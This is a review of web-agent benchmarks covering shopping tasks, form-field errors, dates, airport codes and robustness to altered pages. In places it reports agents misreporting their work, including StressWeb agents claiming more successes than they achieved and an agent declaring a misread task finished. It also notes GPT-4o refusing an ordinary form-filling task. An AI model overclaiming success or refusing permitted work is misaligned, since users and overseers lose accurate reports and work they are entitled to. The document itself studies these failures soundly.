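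Written reasoning doesn't always help, though. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model, on 100 WebShop tasks. It succeeded on 30 with ReAct's method and on 37 with a prompt that left out the reasoning. Each task ran only once, so the difference could be luck. The paper's own method gives the agent a growing library of notes from earlier attempts, such as what a given page allows. This raised the ReAct version's success rate to 42%, but that was the best of ten rounds, chosen afterwards, so it somewhat overstates the method's benefit.

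| Agent | Products in the shop | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (2022) | 1.18 million | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Best trained agent of Yao and colleagues (2022) | 1.18 million | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| *ReAct* (2022) | 1.18 million | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Human experts (2022) | 1.18 million | 82.1 | 59.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with thoughts (2026) | 1.18 million | 45.1 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with thoughts and notes (2026) | 1.18 million | 61.3 | 42.0% |

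GPT-4.1 mini with thoughts has the same task score as the fixed rule but three times its success rate. This is probably because the rule always buys something and gets partial credit, while an agent that runs out of steps gets nothing. Agents with equal task scores can therefore differ greatly in how often they buy what the user wanted. An agent can also have a low success rate despite a much higher task score. In *EvoGuard* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a task score of 57.1 with help from a library of learned skills, but a success rate of 18.5%.

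Agents trained in the shop have the highest recent scores. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a task score of 88.3, above the human experts' 82.1. In *TSBPO* (2026), an agent attempted 500 requests six times each and succeeded in 81% of the 3,000 attempts.

These numbers can't be compared directly with the 2022 ones, because many researchers now use an easier version of the shop. The agent in *TSBPO* chose from only 1,000 products. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses 1,000 products, along with requests written by a program and a limit of 15 actions. A search that returns 50 products then covers a twentieth of the shop, so even a clumsy query will often find the right item. Requests written by a program are probably also closer to the wording of the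 listings than "puffy soles" is. On the other hand, a smaller shop has fewer alternatives that would also earn full marks.

Test sets also vary in size. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures success on 128 tasks, where a success rate of 80% has a standard error of 3.5 points. With that many tasks, a difference of less than about ten points between two methods could be due to chance.

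In *TSBPO*, the agent's failures were concentrated in a small share of the requests, which a single success rate wouldn't show. The agent solved 437 of the 500 requests at least once in six tries. The 63 it never solved account for 378 of its 568 failures, or two-thirds. On the other requests, it failed only 7% of the time. Some of the 63 may be hard, and others may be requests that the scoring program gets wrong, like those the human experts failed. In either case, running the agent again wouldn't have helped much.

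### Wrong options, weak searches and early purchases

Choosing the wrong option is still the most common error in the clearest breakdown, in which Zhu and colleagues sorted the 62 failures from one round of 100 tasks. In half of them, the agent found broadly the right product but got a detail such as the size, colour or quantity wrong. It ran out of steps in 27%, bought something from the wrong category in 15%, and bought something that matched few of the requested attributes in 8%. Getting those details right in the first group alone would have raised the success rate in that round from 38% to 69%.

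Some of these errors occur because the agent never selects an option. *HiPlan* (2025) describes an agent that had to buy a 6.76-fluid-ounce bottle but clicked Buy without choosing a size and got the default. In *SkillPyramid* (2026), agents followed the correct procedure of searching, browsing and buying, but still picked the wrong variant. General advice about how to shop is little help, because the right option differs for every product.

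Agents' searches can be too broad or too specific. The agents in *SkillPyramid* sometimes left a rare but essential word from the request out of the search, then bought a similar product without the feature it described. *DeepShop* (2025), a separate test of shopping agents, reports that agents made searches that were too specific and then failed to try broader ones.

Agents also buy too soon. *HiPlan* reports that some ignored a correct item in the first search results and bought a worse one, or bought without opening the description and so missed requirements such as a lace closure. Agents make similar mistakes in other simulated shops. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 tended to overlook key attributes and recommend a purchase before asking the customer enough questions. *ShoppingBench* (2025) reports a manual review of 60 failed GPT-4.1 runs, in which missing or mismatched attributes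 were the most common cause of failure. It also reports that agents succeeded more often when they had looked at the product details. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the hasty purchases in *HiPlan*.

The prompt can prevent some of these errors and make others more likely. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) prints a WebShop prompt with instructions to choose a colour or size before pressing Buy, and to try new keywords instead of always turning to the next page. A score obtained with that prompt partly reflects what its writers already knew about the shop. Under the same prompt, the agent needn't check descriptions or attributes, which saves steps but would make the lace-closure mistake more likely.

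Finally, an agent can find the right product but fail to buy it. In a task from Zhu and colleagues, five versions of their agent opened the correct page for yellow pillow covers. Four went to the Features tab, pressed Buy Now there, and got an "Invalid action!" message, because the shop accepts a purchase only from the main product page. They kept pressing it until they used up their 15 steps. The fifth had notes about these tabs, so it went back one page and completed the purchase.

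Training in the shop seems to prevent most invalid actions. Only 25 of the agent's more than 20,000 actions in *TSBPO* were invalid. Still, 256 of its 568 failures reached the 15-action limit. The average attempt took fewer than seven actions, so the limit was probably high enough, and the agent was more likely repeating steps without making progress.

### Everything after Buy

WebShop stops before the form-filling part of a real purchase. It has no login, delivery address, payment, order confirmation or returns. Items never go out of stock, and the shop never adds postage to the price. Agents can't put values in the wrong field, misread airport codes or enter wrong dates, because WebShop has no fields for these details.

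WebShop also does not test whether agents falsely claim to have completed a purchase. A valid press of Buy always ends the episode, and the program scores whatever the agent bought. On a real site, the agent might have to enter a card number, pass a security check and then check the next page to see whether the order went through. Yao and colleagues also tried their agents on Amazon and eBay, but they intercepted the purchases, so the agents only searched and browsed there.

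Two further simplifications make the shopping easier. Every request is based on a product that exists, with a price limit above that product's price, so there is always a suitable product to find. The request also states everything the scoring program checks, whereas real customers often leave things out because they forget or haven't decided yet. *ChatShop* (2024) was an early attempt to test agents on incomplete requests by making them question the shopper. One common failure was choosing a product after learning too little.

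### Visa's shoppers who leave things out

In November 2026, the payments company Visa (2026) published results from its Agentic Commerce Benchmark, which tested 22 models from 12 companies on 15 scenarios, such as buying a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Unlike in WebShop, the shopper holds back some requirements, and sometimes the right decision is to buy nothing. The shopper was itself an AI agent with a list of needs, according to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026).

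In one of Visa's scenarios, the shopper wants help choosing a television but at first mentions only the brand a relative suggested and a membership with an outside supplier. The agent must ask about the budget, the video formats the set must support and the shopper's gaming needs. To pass, it has to uncover every listed requirement and then correctly decide whether to buy and what. Visa included the first condition so that an agent couldn't pass by a lucky guess. This makes the test stricter than WebShop, where such a guess earns full marks.

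The models passed 57.2% of attempts. Agents from Google and Meta tied for the best result at 82.2%, a Claude agent was third at 76%, and the worst model passed 28.9%. Roberts describes 15 shopping trips per agent, but Visa says every model attempted each scenario three times, which makes 45 attempts. Visa's numbers fit that total, since 37 passes out of 45 is 82.2% and no whole number out of 15 gives that percentage.

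All three attempts passed in 34.2% of the combinations of model and scenario. If every attempt had had the same 57.2% chance of passing, the figure would have been about 19%, and if each model had always passed or always failed a given scenario, it would have been 57.2%. The models were thus more consistent than equal chances would predict, but one that passed a scenario could still fail it on another attempt.

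Failed attempts that ended in a purchase made up 54% of failures and about 23% of all attempts. Some of these purchases may have been suitable, because an agent also failed if it bought a suitable television without asking about every requirement. Visa found that the models which uncovered the most requirements passed more often (70.2% for the top five, 44.4% for the bottom five), but this was to be expected because uncovering the requirements is part of the pass mark.

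Visa has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a set of products for purchases by AI agents, called Visa Intelligent Commerce, and its announcement presents them as a way to build the trust that consumers lack. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported in October that Visa wants mass adoption of such purchases but that there are still few of them. It isn't obvious which way this interest would bias the test, because Visa has reason to report high scores to encourage people to shop through agents, but also reason to report failures to sell its safeguards.

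The academic paper *EComAgentBench* (2026) found a similar weakness with a different method, varying how many of a shopper's requirements the request only implies. The average accuracy of seven models fell from 51.8% with at most one implied requirement to 27.2% with three or more. Adding explicitly stated requirements did not have this effect. Nearly all the models read the customer's profile, which contained some of the missing information, but they often failed to use it.

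Visa's test also ends before checkout, so an agent can pass without typing an address or a card number. The 57.2% result measures how well agents work out what to buy. Visa plans to add payment and order placement later.

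## Errors counted by type of form field

WebShop has almost no fields to fill in, and a MiniWoB success rate doesn't show which field an agent got wrong. Several studies since 2024 have scored form filling by individual field or control, which makes it possible to distinguish errors of understanding from errors of operation. In an error of understanding, the agent chooses the wrong value, such as the airport code SJC for San José in Costa Rica. In an error of operation, it has the right value but fails to enter it, perhaps because it can't work the calendar. The two kinds need different remedies, since a better calendar tool won't help an agent that is looking for the wrong date.

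### Knowing the value but missing the field

In *FormFactory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 25 web forms, ranging from scholarship applications to health insurance claims. Each form comes with 50 documents or descriptions, such as a CV, and in each attempt the agent has to find the relevant details in one of them and enter them in the form. There are 1,250 attempts and 13,800 values to enter, or about 11 per attempt. The model receives a screenshot and returns a list of clicks, given as screen coordinates, and text to type, which a program then carries out.

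The researchers report two measures. Click is the share of fields for which the agent clicked the correct element. Value is the share for which the correct content appears anywhere in the model's output, even if the agent typed it into the wrong box. On the invented flight form, an agent that swapped London Gatwick and San José would still get full marks for Value.

| Value score | Text | Drop-down | Checkbox | Date | Whole forms |
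|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 97.1% | 98.9% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 99.0% | 76.1% | 99.7% | 70.7% |
| Grok 3 | 96.2% | 91.2% | 92.4% | 97.9% | 70.7% |
| Doubao-vision-pro-32k | 94.2% | 89.7% | 38.6% | 92.1% | 64.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.2% | 66.2% | 72.0% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| *Best Click score of any model* | 4.6% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |

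GPT-4o did badly mainly because it often refused the task. The other five models nearly always produced the right date but never clicked a date field correctly, so their errors on these fields came almost entirely from operating the field.

The whole-form column is probably an average over fields, not the share of perfect forms. Qwen-VL-Max had the 1.1% Click score but hit only 4.6% of text boxes and no checkboxes or dates, so it could hardly have clicked everything correctly on 1.1% of forms. The 72.7% therefore doesn't mean that it had the right content for every field on nearly three-quarters of forms.

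The Click scores are so low partly because, as Li and colleagues point out, these models had no training in predicting exact pixel positions. The agent also listed all its actions for a page at once, so it never saw whether a click had missed or what an open calendar looked like. The highest Click score, 11.1%, was for the large boxes for long descriptions, where an imprecise click can still land inside. Drawing rulers along the edges of the screenshot helped a little on simple forms and hardly at all on complex ones.

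Newer models are far better at this. Gemini 3 Flash, given only screenshots, succeeded on 85.4% of tasks in a 2026 test of individual controls. The near-zero clicking results came from 2025 models working without feedback.

### Agents that could type but not fill in a form

Li and Waldo (2024) designed *WebSuite* to identify which step makes an agent fail. They divide web actions into operational ones (clicking, typing, selecting options), navigational ones (going to an address, using a menu, moving back and forward) and informational ones (finding, filtering and searching for information, filling in a form, reviewing it for mistakes). Most of these actions have their own small test pages. The researchers also built a simple shop where an agent has to perform several of these actions in a row. Every page logs what the agent does, so they can trace a failed order to a particular step.

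Two agents each ran every test eight times. The older one, natbot, reads pages as text. It made no errors with text, phone number or date fields, checkboxes or drop-downs, but it completed a complex form in only one of eight runs. In the shopping test, it added the right laptop to the cart in all eight runs but entered the delivery details correctly in only one.

Occasional slips in individual fields don't explain this. Natbot had no failures in 56 typing and selecting trials, so its true accuracy on such actions was probably at least 95%. At 95%, and with independent errors, it would complete a ten-field form about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Something about the form as a whole must have caused the failures. Li and Waldo mention agents that stop after filling in one field, which leaves the form incomplete even though every keystroke is correct. They also found that natbot misunderstood a different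 task. When asked to show orders from the USA, it searched for "USA" in the column of names.

SeeAct, the other agent, uses screenshots as well as text. It never managed to choose from a drop-down, which is partly why it never completed the complex form. The two agents scored similarly on that form for quite different reasons, so a developer would have to fix different problems in each.

On its own test page, natbot completed a basic form in two of eight tries, while in the shop it handled the basic form every time. Eight tries is a very small sample, and both agents are long out of date. The finding that holds up best is that success on single controls can greatly overstate success on whole forms, even more than compounding the error rates would predict.

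### Fields that call for judgement

*TUR[K]INGBENCH* (Xu, Kordi and colleagues, 2025) uses 158 pages from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid jobs such as rating sentences. The pages average 15.6 fields each. Unlike MiniWoB's pages, they were made for human workers, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to answer.

One vision version of GPT-4 scored 73.3% on checkboxes, 34.2% on radio buttons, 16.4% on short text boxes and 15.5% on long ones. These scores don't show that text boxes are the hardest to operate, because radio buttons and text boxes are graded differently. A radio button answer must match what most workers chose, while a text answer earns marks for sharing words with a worker's answer, so a good answer in different words can score low. It is safer to compare models on the same kind of field. InternVL, an open model, scored between 46% and 48% on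 short text boxes, about three times GPT-4's score, and Xu and colleagues could not explain why.

They also checked 134 of GPT-4o's answers by hand and agreed with 80 of them. The model repeatedly entered a placeholder, such as "//incorrect options//", where the task asked for actual incorrect answers, and a text box accepts either.

The benchmark provides little evidence of how well models fill in booking forms. It has no date fields, and the researchers gave the models the names of the fields to fill in, which removes much of the risk of choosing the wrong field.

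### One control at a time, in 2026

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence on individual controls. It tests agents on 97 kinds of control, with 30 tasks for each, on pages built mostly from three popular web component libraries. A typical task takes a person two actions. A program checks the control's final value after the agent has pressed any OK or Apply button the control has.

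Six general models attempted the tasks in four set-ups. Three used the same harness and differed only in the view of the page and the way of pointing at it. The fourth used a separate package, Browser-Use, which gives the model more information from the DOM and lets it take up to four actions per turn.

| Average success rate | Browser-Use | Accessibility tree and screenshot | Numbered boxes on screenshot | Screenshot only |
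|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkboxes, radio buttons and similar | 97.2% | 85.7% | 83.3% | 79.0% |
| Dates and times | 83.4% | 76.2% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Sliders, colour pickers and similar | 74.0% | 53.8% | 53.9% | 56.2% |

In the shared harness, the models failed on date fields 41% of the time with a screenshot alone and 24% of the time with the accessibility tree added. They got the same instructions in both cases, so they should have misunderstood the date about equally often. At least 17 of the 41 percentage points therefore seem to come from trouble finding and operating the date control.

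Agents succeeded on 53.1% of attempts with HTML's built-in drop-down list, a surprisingly low rate for a field that takes a person 1.4 actions on average. A likely reason is that the browser draws the open list outside the page, so it may not appear in the agent's screenshot.

Guan and colleagues also sorted the 8,864 failed runs of five models by cause. Wrong values caused only 3.6% of the failures. In 19.9%, the agent opened a menu or selection but lost it before finishing with it. In 11.6%, it never pressed the button that confirms the choice, and in 11.2% it missed its target or acted on the wrong one. Separately, a language model labelled another model's failures. The shares were quite different for most causes, including 31.6% for wrong targets, but wrong values again accounted for about 3%.

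That figure certainly underestimates the share of failures that would involve wrong values in real bookings. Each task concerns a single control, and most instructions give the value in words, though some tasks show it in a picture, so there is little to misunderstand. Many of the failures also involve sliders or dragging, but excluding these would raise the share of wrong values only to about 5%.

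*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) supports the same view. It tested models by showing them a static screenshot and asking where to click to put a control into a given state. On web pages, Gemini 2.5 Flash pointed to the right control in 47.0% of cases but to the part that would set it correctly in only 11.8%. Adding a written description of the target barely changed the second figure (11.9%), while adding a box around the place to click, which Gemini had drawn in a separate step, raised it to 24.7%. The model needed much more help with where to click than with what to look for. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a single click is a harsh test for a calendar, which usually takes several.

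### The right value in the wrong field

*Finetuning LLMs for Automatic Form Interaction on Web-Browser in Selenium Testing Framework* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of how values end up in the wrong place. The models read a form's HTML and write a script to fill it in with Selenium, a tool that controls a browser from code. On forms from public websites, GPT-4o's scripts ran without an error about half the time and filled in 39% of the fields correctly. The most common failure was matching a correct action, such as "fill email", to the wrong element.

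Sometimes the script chose a text box's wrapper, an invisible container used to position the box on the page. In one example, the script tried to type an address into a container named "mail", and the browser raised an error because containers don't accept text. In other cases, the script chose a hidden or disabled copy of the field, so nothing visible happened and the real field stayed empty.

A script can also pick a field outside the form. If the form and the bar at the top of the page both have a field with the same name, a script that searches the whole page may find the wrong one. An airline's page could easily cause this error, since it may have separate searches for flights, hotels and cars, each with its own date field. Some scripts clicked the first radio button in a group, whatever its label.

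Labels cause a related problem. If a page's code links the word "From" to its text box, the accessibility tree lists a text box called "From". If the word only appears next to the box on the screen, the tree may list a text box with no name, and the agent has to guess from the order of the elements or look at a screenshot. Li and Waldo saw this with a button that had only an icon, which natbot couldn't use until they added a label to the code.

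Web agents probably make some of these errors less often than Selenium scripts, because an agent gets a new view of the page after each step or batch of steps, while a script runs without the model seeing the page again. Accessibility trees normally leave out hidden fields and plain containers, which also helps agents. Lookalike fields remain a problem because they are real fields that are visible and usable.

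*Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) classifies the errors Gemini 1.5 Pro made on recorded web tasks. It attributes 20.3% of them to the agent confusing similar-looking elements, often because the shortened page code left out the details that distinguish them, and 21.5% to faulty reasoning. Most of the rest were defensible choices or faults in the benchmark, so confusion between similar elements caused nearly half of the clear mistakes. Crowded pages make this confusion worse for agents that rely on screenshots. Guan and colleagues found that moderate clutter cut success by 14.3 points with screenshots alone but by only 0.2 points with the accessibility tree.

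None of these studies counts how often an agent swaps the values of two fields of the same kind, such as From and To. The finished form looks the same whether the swap was an error of understanding or of operation. Given "I need to get to Gatwick from San José", an agent could take the first place as the origin, or it could understand the request but click the wrong one of two unlabelled boxes.

### Airport and station codes

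Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often web agents enter the wrong airport or station code. MiniWoB's flight task has no separate count of this error. The explanation below covers how the error can happen but gives no evidence of how often it does.

Many cities have several airports. "London" could mean Heathrow, Gatwick, Stansted or others, and airlines also use the code LON for all of them together. If the instruction gives only "London", the agent has to choose LON, pick one airport or ask the user. Heathrow could be a reasonable guess but still be wrong for a user who lives next to Gatwick.

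An agent can also enter a code from memory instead of reading it from the page. Places with similar names can have similar codes, as with SJC (San Jose, California) and SJO (San José, Costa Rica). The same code can also refer to different places on different sites. BHM is Birmingham New Street on a British rail site and Birmingham, Alabama, on an airline's. An agent that types a code from memory and accepts the first suggestion may never compare the full name with the request.

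Reading the code can also lead to errors. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) includes an example in which a model had to find the arrival airport in the record of a flight from Munich to Stockholm Arlanda via Helsinki. The record gives ARN for the airport, STO for the city and HEL for the arrival airport of the first leg. The model confused the levels of the record. A results page that shows each leg separately could mislead an agent in the same way.

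The last mechanism is purely an error in operating the field. If the agent types "San José" into an autocomplete field and moves on without choosing a suggestion, the text stays visible, but the site doesn't record it as the airport. Some sites then show an error, some clear the box, and some keep the previous airport. A screenshot taken before the site reacts would look correct. No autocomplete control is among the 15 hardest in *ComponentBench*, so Guan and colleagues' agents must have averaged at least 59% on each kind. These scores don't distinguish failing to choose a suggestion from choosing the wrong one.

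### Dates, from WILBUR to 2026

In *WILBUR*, Lutz, Bohra and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 Turbo agent on 15 real websites. They report that the date selectors on Google Flights and Booking.com were a large source of errors. The agent tended to get stuck trying to operate them until the run failed, although the paper doesn't count how often. Three simpler versions of the agent had success rates between 0% and 2.4% on Google Flights.

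The agent's performance was easier to improve on Booking.com. Its success rate there rose from 4.5% without help to 38.6% with the full method, which supplied examples and advice drawn from its earlier runs. The site's date fields evidently did not prevent success on every task. The agent saw pages only as text, so it had to choose dates from a calendar without seeing the layout.

Two years later, agents handle dates much better but still not reliably. In *ComponentBench*, six models with the most helpful tools averaged 83.4% on date and time tasks, so they still failed about one in six. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) included 20 date pickers and 20 time pickers among its 136 simple tasks and calls these controls particularly demanding. Five models succeeded on 67% to 85% of the simple tasks overall, compared with 97.9% for people. The researchers work for UiPath, which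 sells automation software and included its own agent in the test.

In *ClawBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to propose meeting times on the live scheduling site Doodle but couldn't select cells in the weekly grid. It tried about a dozen scripts to get around the grid and gave up after 47 turns without submitting anything. Another run succeeded by clicking each date and typing the time.

The errors an agent can make with a date depend on the kind of control. A calendar usually opens on the current month or the month of a previous choice. An agent that clicks the 3 without changing the month may pick 3 December when the correct date is 3 April. HTML-T5 may have made this mistake with MiniWoB's November dates.

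Date ranges need more steps. On many sites, the first click sets the departure date, the second sets the return date, and a third restarts the selection, so an agent that tries to correct the return date may change the departure date. In *ComponentBench*, agents succeeded 48.9% of the time with controls for a range of dates and times, the lowest rate for any date control. People needed 10.5 actions on average to use them. If agents needed as many actions as people, 48.9% would correspond to about 93% accuracy per action, while the 53.1% for ordinary drop-downs, which take fewer actions, would correspond to only 64%. Ranges seem to be hard mainly because they take many actions, and the limit of 20 steps left little room for corrections.

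The main risk with a typed date is swapping the day and month. In an ordinary year, the swap gives a different valid date for 132 days, such as 3 April, and makes no difference for 12, such as 4 April. For the other 221, it gives a month above 12, which a site should reject. If users chose dates evenly through the year, a form would therefore catch most swaps but miss more than a third. A booking site would normally reject some of the remaining swaps because the dates would be in the past.

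Pop-up calendars avoid this ambiguity by showing the name of the month but, unlike typed fields, require the agent to find the right page. The browser's own date field shows the date in the user's regional format but stores it with the year first, so the correct text depends on whether the harness types keys or sets the stored value directly. The Selenium study avoids the issue by telling its models always to write month, day and year in that order, which would produce wrong dates on a British form. Measuring the effect of the control itself would require keeping the task fixed and replacing only the date field, as *WebPageBench* (2026) allows.

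### Which remedy fits which error

The most direct remedy for errors of operation is a ready-made function, and Lutz and colleagues suggest adding such functions for common complex controls. With a function that takes a field and a date, the model would only have to supply 3 April, and tested code would open the calendar, change the month and click the day. This would help with calendars that the code recognises, but not with an unusual one like Doodle's grid, and it would not correct a date the model had misunderstood.

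Better feedback also helps agents operate form fields. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes custom drop-downs that don't respond to the standard command for selecting an option. Its harness reports why the action failed, and the prompt forbids trying the same action twice. The agent can then click to open the list and choose the option, as a person would.

Feedback is useful only if the agent has another way to proceed. WILBUR compared the page before and after each action, since a failed action often changes nothing, and went back to try something else if there was no progress. Adding this to the basic agent raised its overall success rate from 34.4% to 40.6%, but success fell from 2.4% to 0% on Google Flights and from 4.5% to 2.3% on Booking.com. Both drops are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that going back helped with date selectors.

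Structured input helps the agent avoid misunderstanding the request. If the user or another program supplies "origin: LGW, destination: SJO, date: 2027-04-03", the agent doesn't have to guess the airport or the order of day and month. Someone still has to choose the right code, but can do so before the run, from a list with full names. The agent must still enter the values, so it can make the same mistakes with calendars and lookalike fields.

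A site could remove those as well by giving the agent functions that send the values directly, without a form. This works only for tasks the functions cover. In *MCPWorld* (2025), an agent restricted to such functions succeeded on 53.2% of tasks in ordinary software, compared with 70.7% using the screen and 75.1% using both. A sensible design would use a function where one exists and the form otherwise.

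Reading the fields back before the final action can catch both kinds of error, provided that the agent reads the form's current contents instead of relying on its record of what it typed. This check would reveal an empty airport field, a date in the wrong month or a From and To in the wrong order. For airport codes, the agent should compare the full names, because "San Jose, California" is much easier to recognise as wrong than SJC.

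An agent that has misread the request will check the form against its own misreading. Guan and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-5.4 mini had to reorder a column of cards to match a reference picture. It misread the picture, concluded that the cards were already in order and used all 20 steps reporting that it had finished. Rereading the form is more likely to help if the agent goes back to the user's exact words, or if the user sees the dates and full airport names before the agent submits a flight booking. Li and Waldo list reviewing a form for mistakes as one of their actions, but they didn't build a test for it.

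## Experiments that change the task, the page or the network

An agent may fail to book a flight on a real site because the task is too long, the layout is unfamiliar or the connection is slow, and a single failed run doesn't show which. Researchers can separate these causes by running the agent on a set of tasks twice, changing only one condition, and measuring how far the score falls. They do this on pages they control, since a live site could change between the two runs.

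If an agent's success rate falls from 42% to 30%, the loss can be stated as 12 percentage points or as 29% of its successes. The relative loss can seem large even for an agent that rarely succeeded to begin with, so the figures below are mostly in percentage points.

### Joining MiniWoB tasks together

*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* tests agents on longer tasks. Its benchmark, CompWoB, combines MiniWoB's basic tasks into 50 longer ones, each with two to eight parts. Forty use only tasks that existing agents got right at least 80% of the time on average, and the other ten include a somewhat harder one. The combined tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as the basic ones.

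In one combined task, the agent had to click button ONE, click button TWO, tick three boxes labelled whX, 1Nk and fUK3, and press Submit. An agent using GPT-3.5 and the RCI prompting method skipped button ONE, tried to type into button TWO and ticked a fourth box that the instruction didn't mention. Another agent, which had to select the option yE and then enter "Juan" in a text field, typed yE into the text field instead of selecting it.

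| Success rate | Basic tasks | Combined tasks | Combined tasks, instruction reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agents, average (GPT-3.5 on combined tasks) | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| RCI with GPT-4 | 94.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuned agents, average | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| HTML-T5++ (best fine-tuned agent) | 95.2% | 61.5% | 34.3% |

Small errors compounding across a task's parts explain little of the drop. If each part succeeded 94% of the time, independently of the others, a two-part task would succeed 88% of the time and an eight-part task 61%. The predicted average over the 50 tasks, most of which have two or three parts, is about 85%, and the prompted agents scored 60 points below that.

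HTML-T5++ scored 100% on every easy basic task for which the paper lists a result. Multiplying those scores predicts 100% on the 40 combinations of easy tasks, but it succeeded on about 64% of attempts at them. Multiplication still gives a rough idea of which combinations are harder, with a correlation of 0.69 between predicted and actual success rates across the 50 tasks. Agents also tended to do worse when the instruction was longer or the page's code more deeply nested.

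The most likely explanation is that the agents had never seen such combinations. The fine-tuned agents had trained only on pages with a single task. The prompted agents scored 94.0% when they had worked examples of the task they were doing, but on CompWoB they had examples of one or two parts of the task at most, and sometimes none. The paper's reason for giving them less help is that nobody can prepare examples for every request a user might make. That is reasonable, but it means the 69-point drop isn't due to the longer tasks alone.

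Moving to a new page lowered GPT-4 with RCI's success rate more than adding parts to a task did. It succeeded on 71.5% of attempts at two-part tasks made from easy tasks, 57.0% with three parts and 58.4% with four to eight. Its success rate was 11.6% on the five tasks where the page changes partway through, for example from a login form to an inbox, compared with 69.8% for HTML-T5++. RCI writes a plan at the start, before the agent has seen the second page, whereas HTML-T5++ chooses each action from the current page. This difference may explain the gap, but five tasks are too few to prove it. If it does, it would matter for airline bookings, which usually take several pages.

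The researchers also reversed the order in which the instruction mentions the actions, without changing the order in which the agent must do them, as in "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button". This lowered the fine-tuned agents' scores by 24 points and the prompted agents' scores by seven. People do phrase requests this way, for example when they ask an agent to book a flight once it has checked that the fare includes a bag. Many forms can be filled in any order, so this kind of mistake would do most harm where one step depends on another.

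### Later models on ten generated sites

These experiments date from 2023, and their models are long out of date. Newer models can do better than multiplying the success rates of individual subtasks would predict, as they did on Wan and colleagues' chains of 20 subtasks, but those agents sent requests to a server instead of using web pages.

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on ten working websites, including a shop, a restaurant booking system, a calendar and a ride-hailing service. AI agents generated the sites, and the researchers then checked them by hand. The 149 tasks take a person seven steps on average, about as many as CompWoB's. Before the researchers changed anything, GPT-5.2 passed 55.5% of the checkpoints in these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 55.0%, and people passed all of them. A checkpoint is a milestone such as reaching the right page or completing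 the required fields, so the models presumably finished a smaller share of the tasks in full.

The harness probably accounts for part of the gap between the models and people. The models took between 49 and 80 steps on average to do what people did in seven, and o4-mini, an older and smaller model, had the highest score at 61.4%. The newest models in the test are also about a year old. The results still show that these models, in this harness, did not reliably complete long tasks on clean, working pages.

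Bai and colleagues then ran the same tasks under six altered conditions.

| Condition | Average of eight models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Steps for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.9% | 55.5% | 55.0% | 7.0 |
| Page code with split text and hidden decoys | 49.8% | 49.6% | 51.5% | 7.0 |
| Clicks and typing that fail at random | 46.1% | 45.5% | 47.7% | 10.3 |
| Text and controls resized, rotated or moved | 45.8% | 49.1% | 41.6% | 7.0 |
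| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 39.8% | 42.3% | 9.7 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | 31.3% | 29.0% | 39.0% | 7.8 |
| Some buttons need a double click, without a notice | 26.2% | 23.4% | 28.9% | 7.7 |

People passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions, so none of the changes made the tasks impossible. When 35% of actions failed, people took 10.3 steps, which suggests that they simply repeated each failed action, since that would take 7/0.65, or about 10.8 steps. The agents had up to 100 steps, so they could have done the same, but they lost eight points on average.

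The double-click conditions caused the largest drops. A single click only selected the button, and most agents didn't work out that a second, quick click was necessary. In 96% of these runs, the agent performed exactly the same action at least twice in a row, and the longest streak was 92. Agents also repeated actions in 58% of runs on the unchanged sites, so the altered rule made an existing problem more common. Even a written notice on the page raised the average by only five points.

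Few booking sites require a double click, though some online file managers do. More generally, an agent may keep trying a control that works differently from what it expects, such as a calendar that requires the user to press Apply after picking a date. The agents were also poor at noticing their failures. They reported more successes than they had achieved even on the unchanged sites, and up to 5.3 times as many when buttons needed a double click.

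### The same sites in designs from different periods

A site can also change its appearance and still work normally. For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs. Five designs are based on archived pages and imitate periods from about 2000 to 2025, and the sixth is minimal. The articles, products and tasks are the same in every design. Agents have to look up facts, compare products, or place an order and report its confirmation code.

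The designs differ in how they work as well as in how they look. The oldest encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and offers no suggestions. On the newest news site, the agent has to click an icon before typing a search, and the newest shop has pop-up advertisements. The shop uses WebShop's products, and its minimal design is WebShop's interface. Pages in that minimal design have about four interactive elements on average, compared with 35 in the 2025 design, so agents tested on WebShop have had far fewer buttons and links to choose from than they would in a modern shop.

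People succeeded on 97.1% of the tasks in every design. The table compares them with two small open models, Qwen-3 VL 8B, which can read screenshots, and Qwen-3 4B, which reads only text.

| Success rate by design | Oldest | Second | Third | Fourth | Newest | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, screenshot with numbered boxes | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
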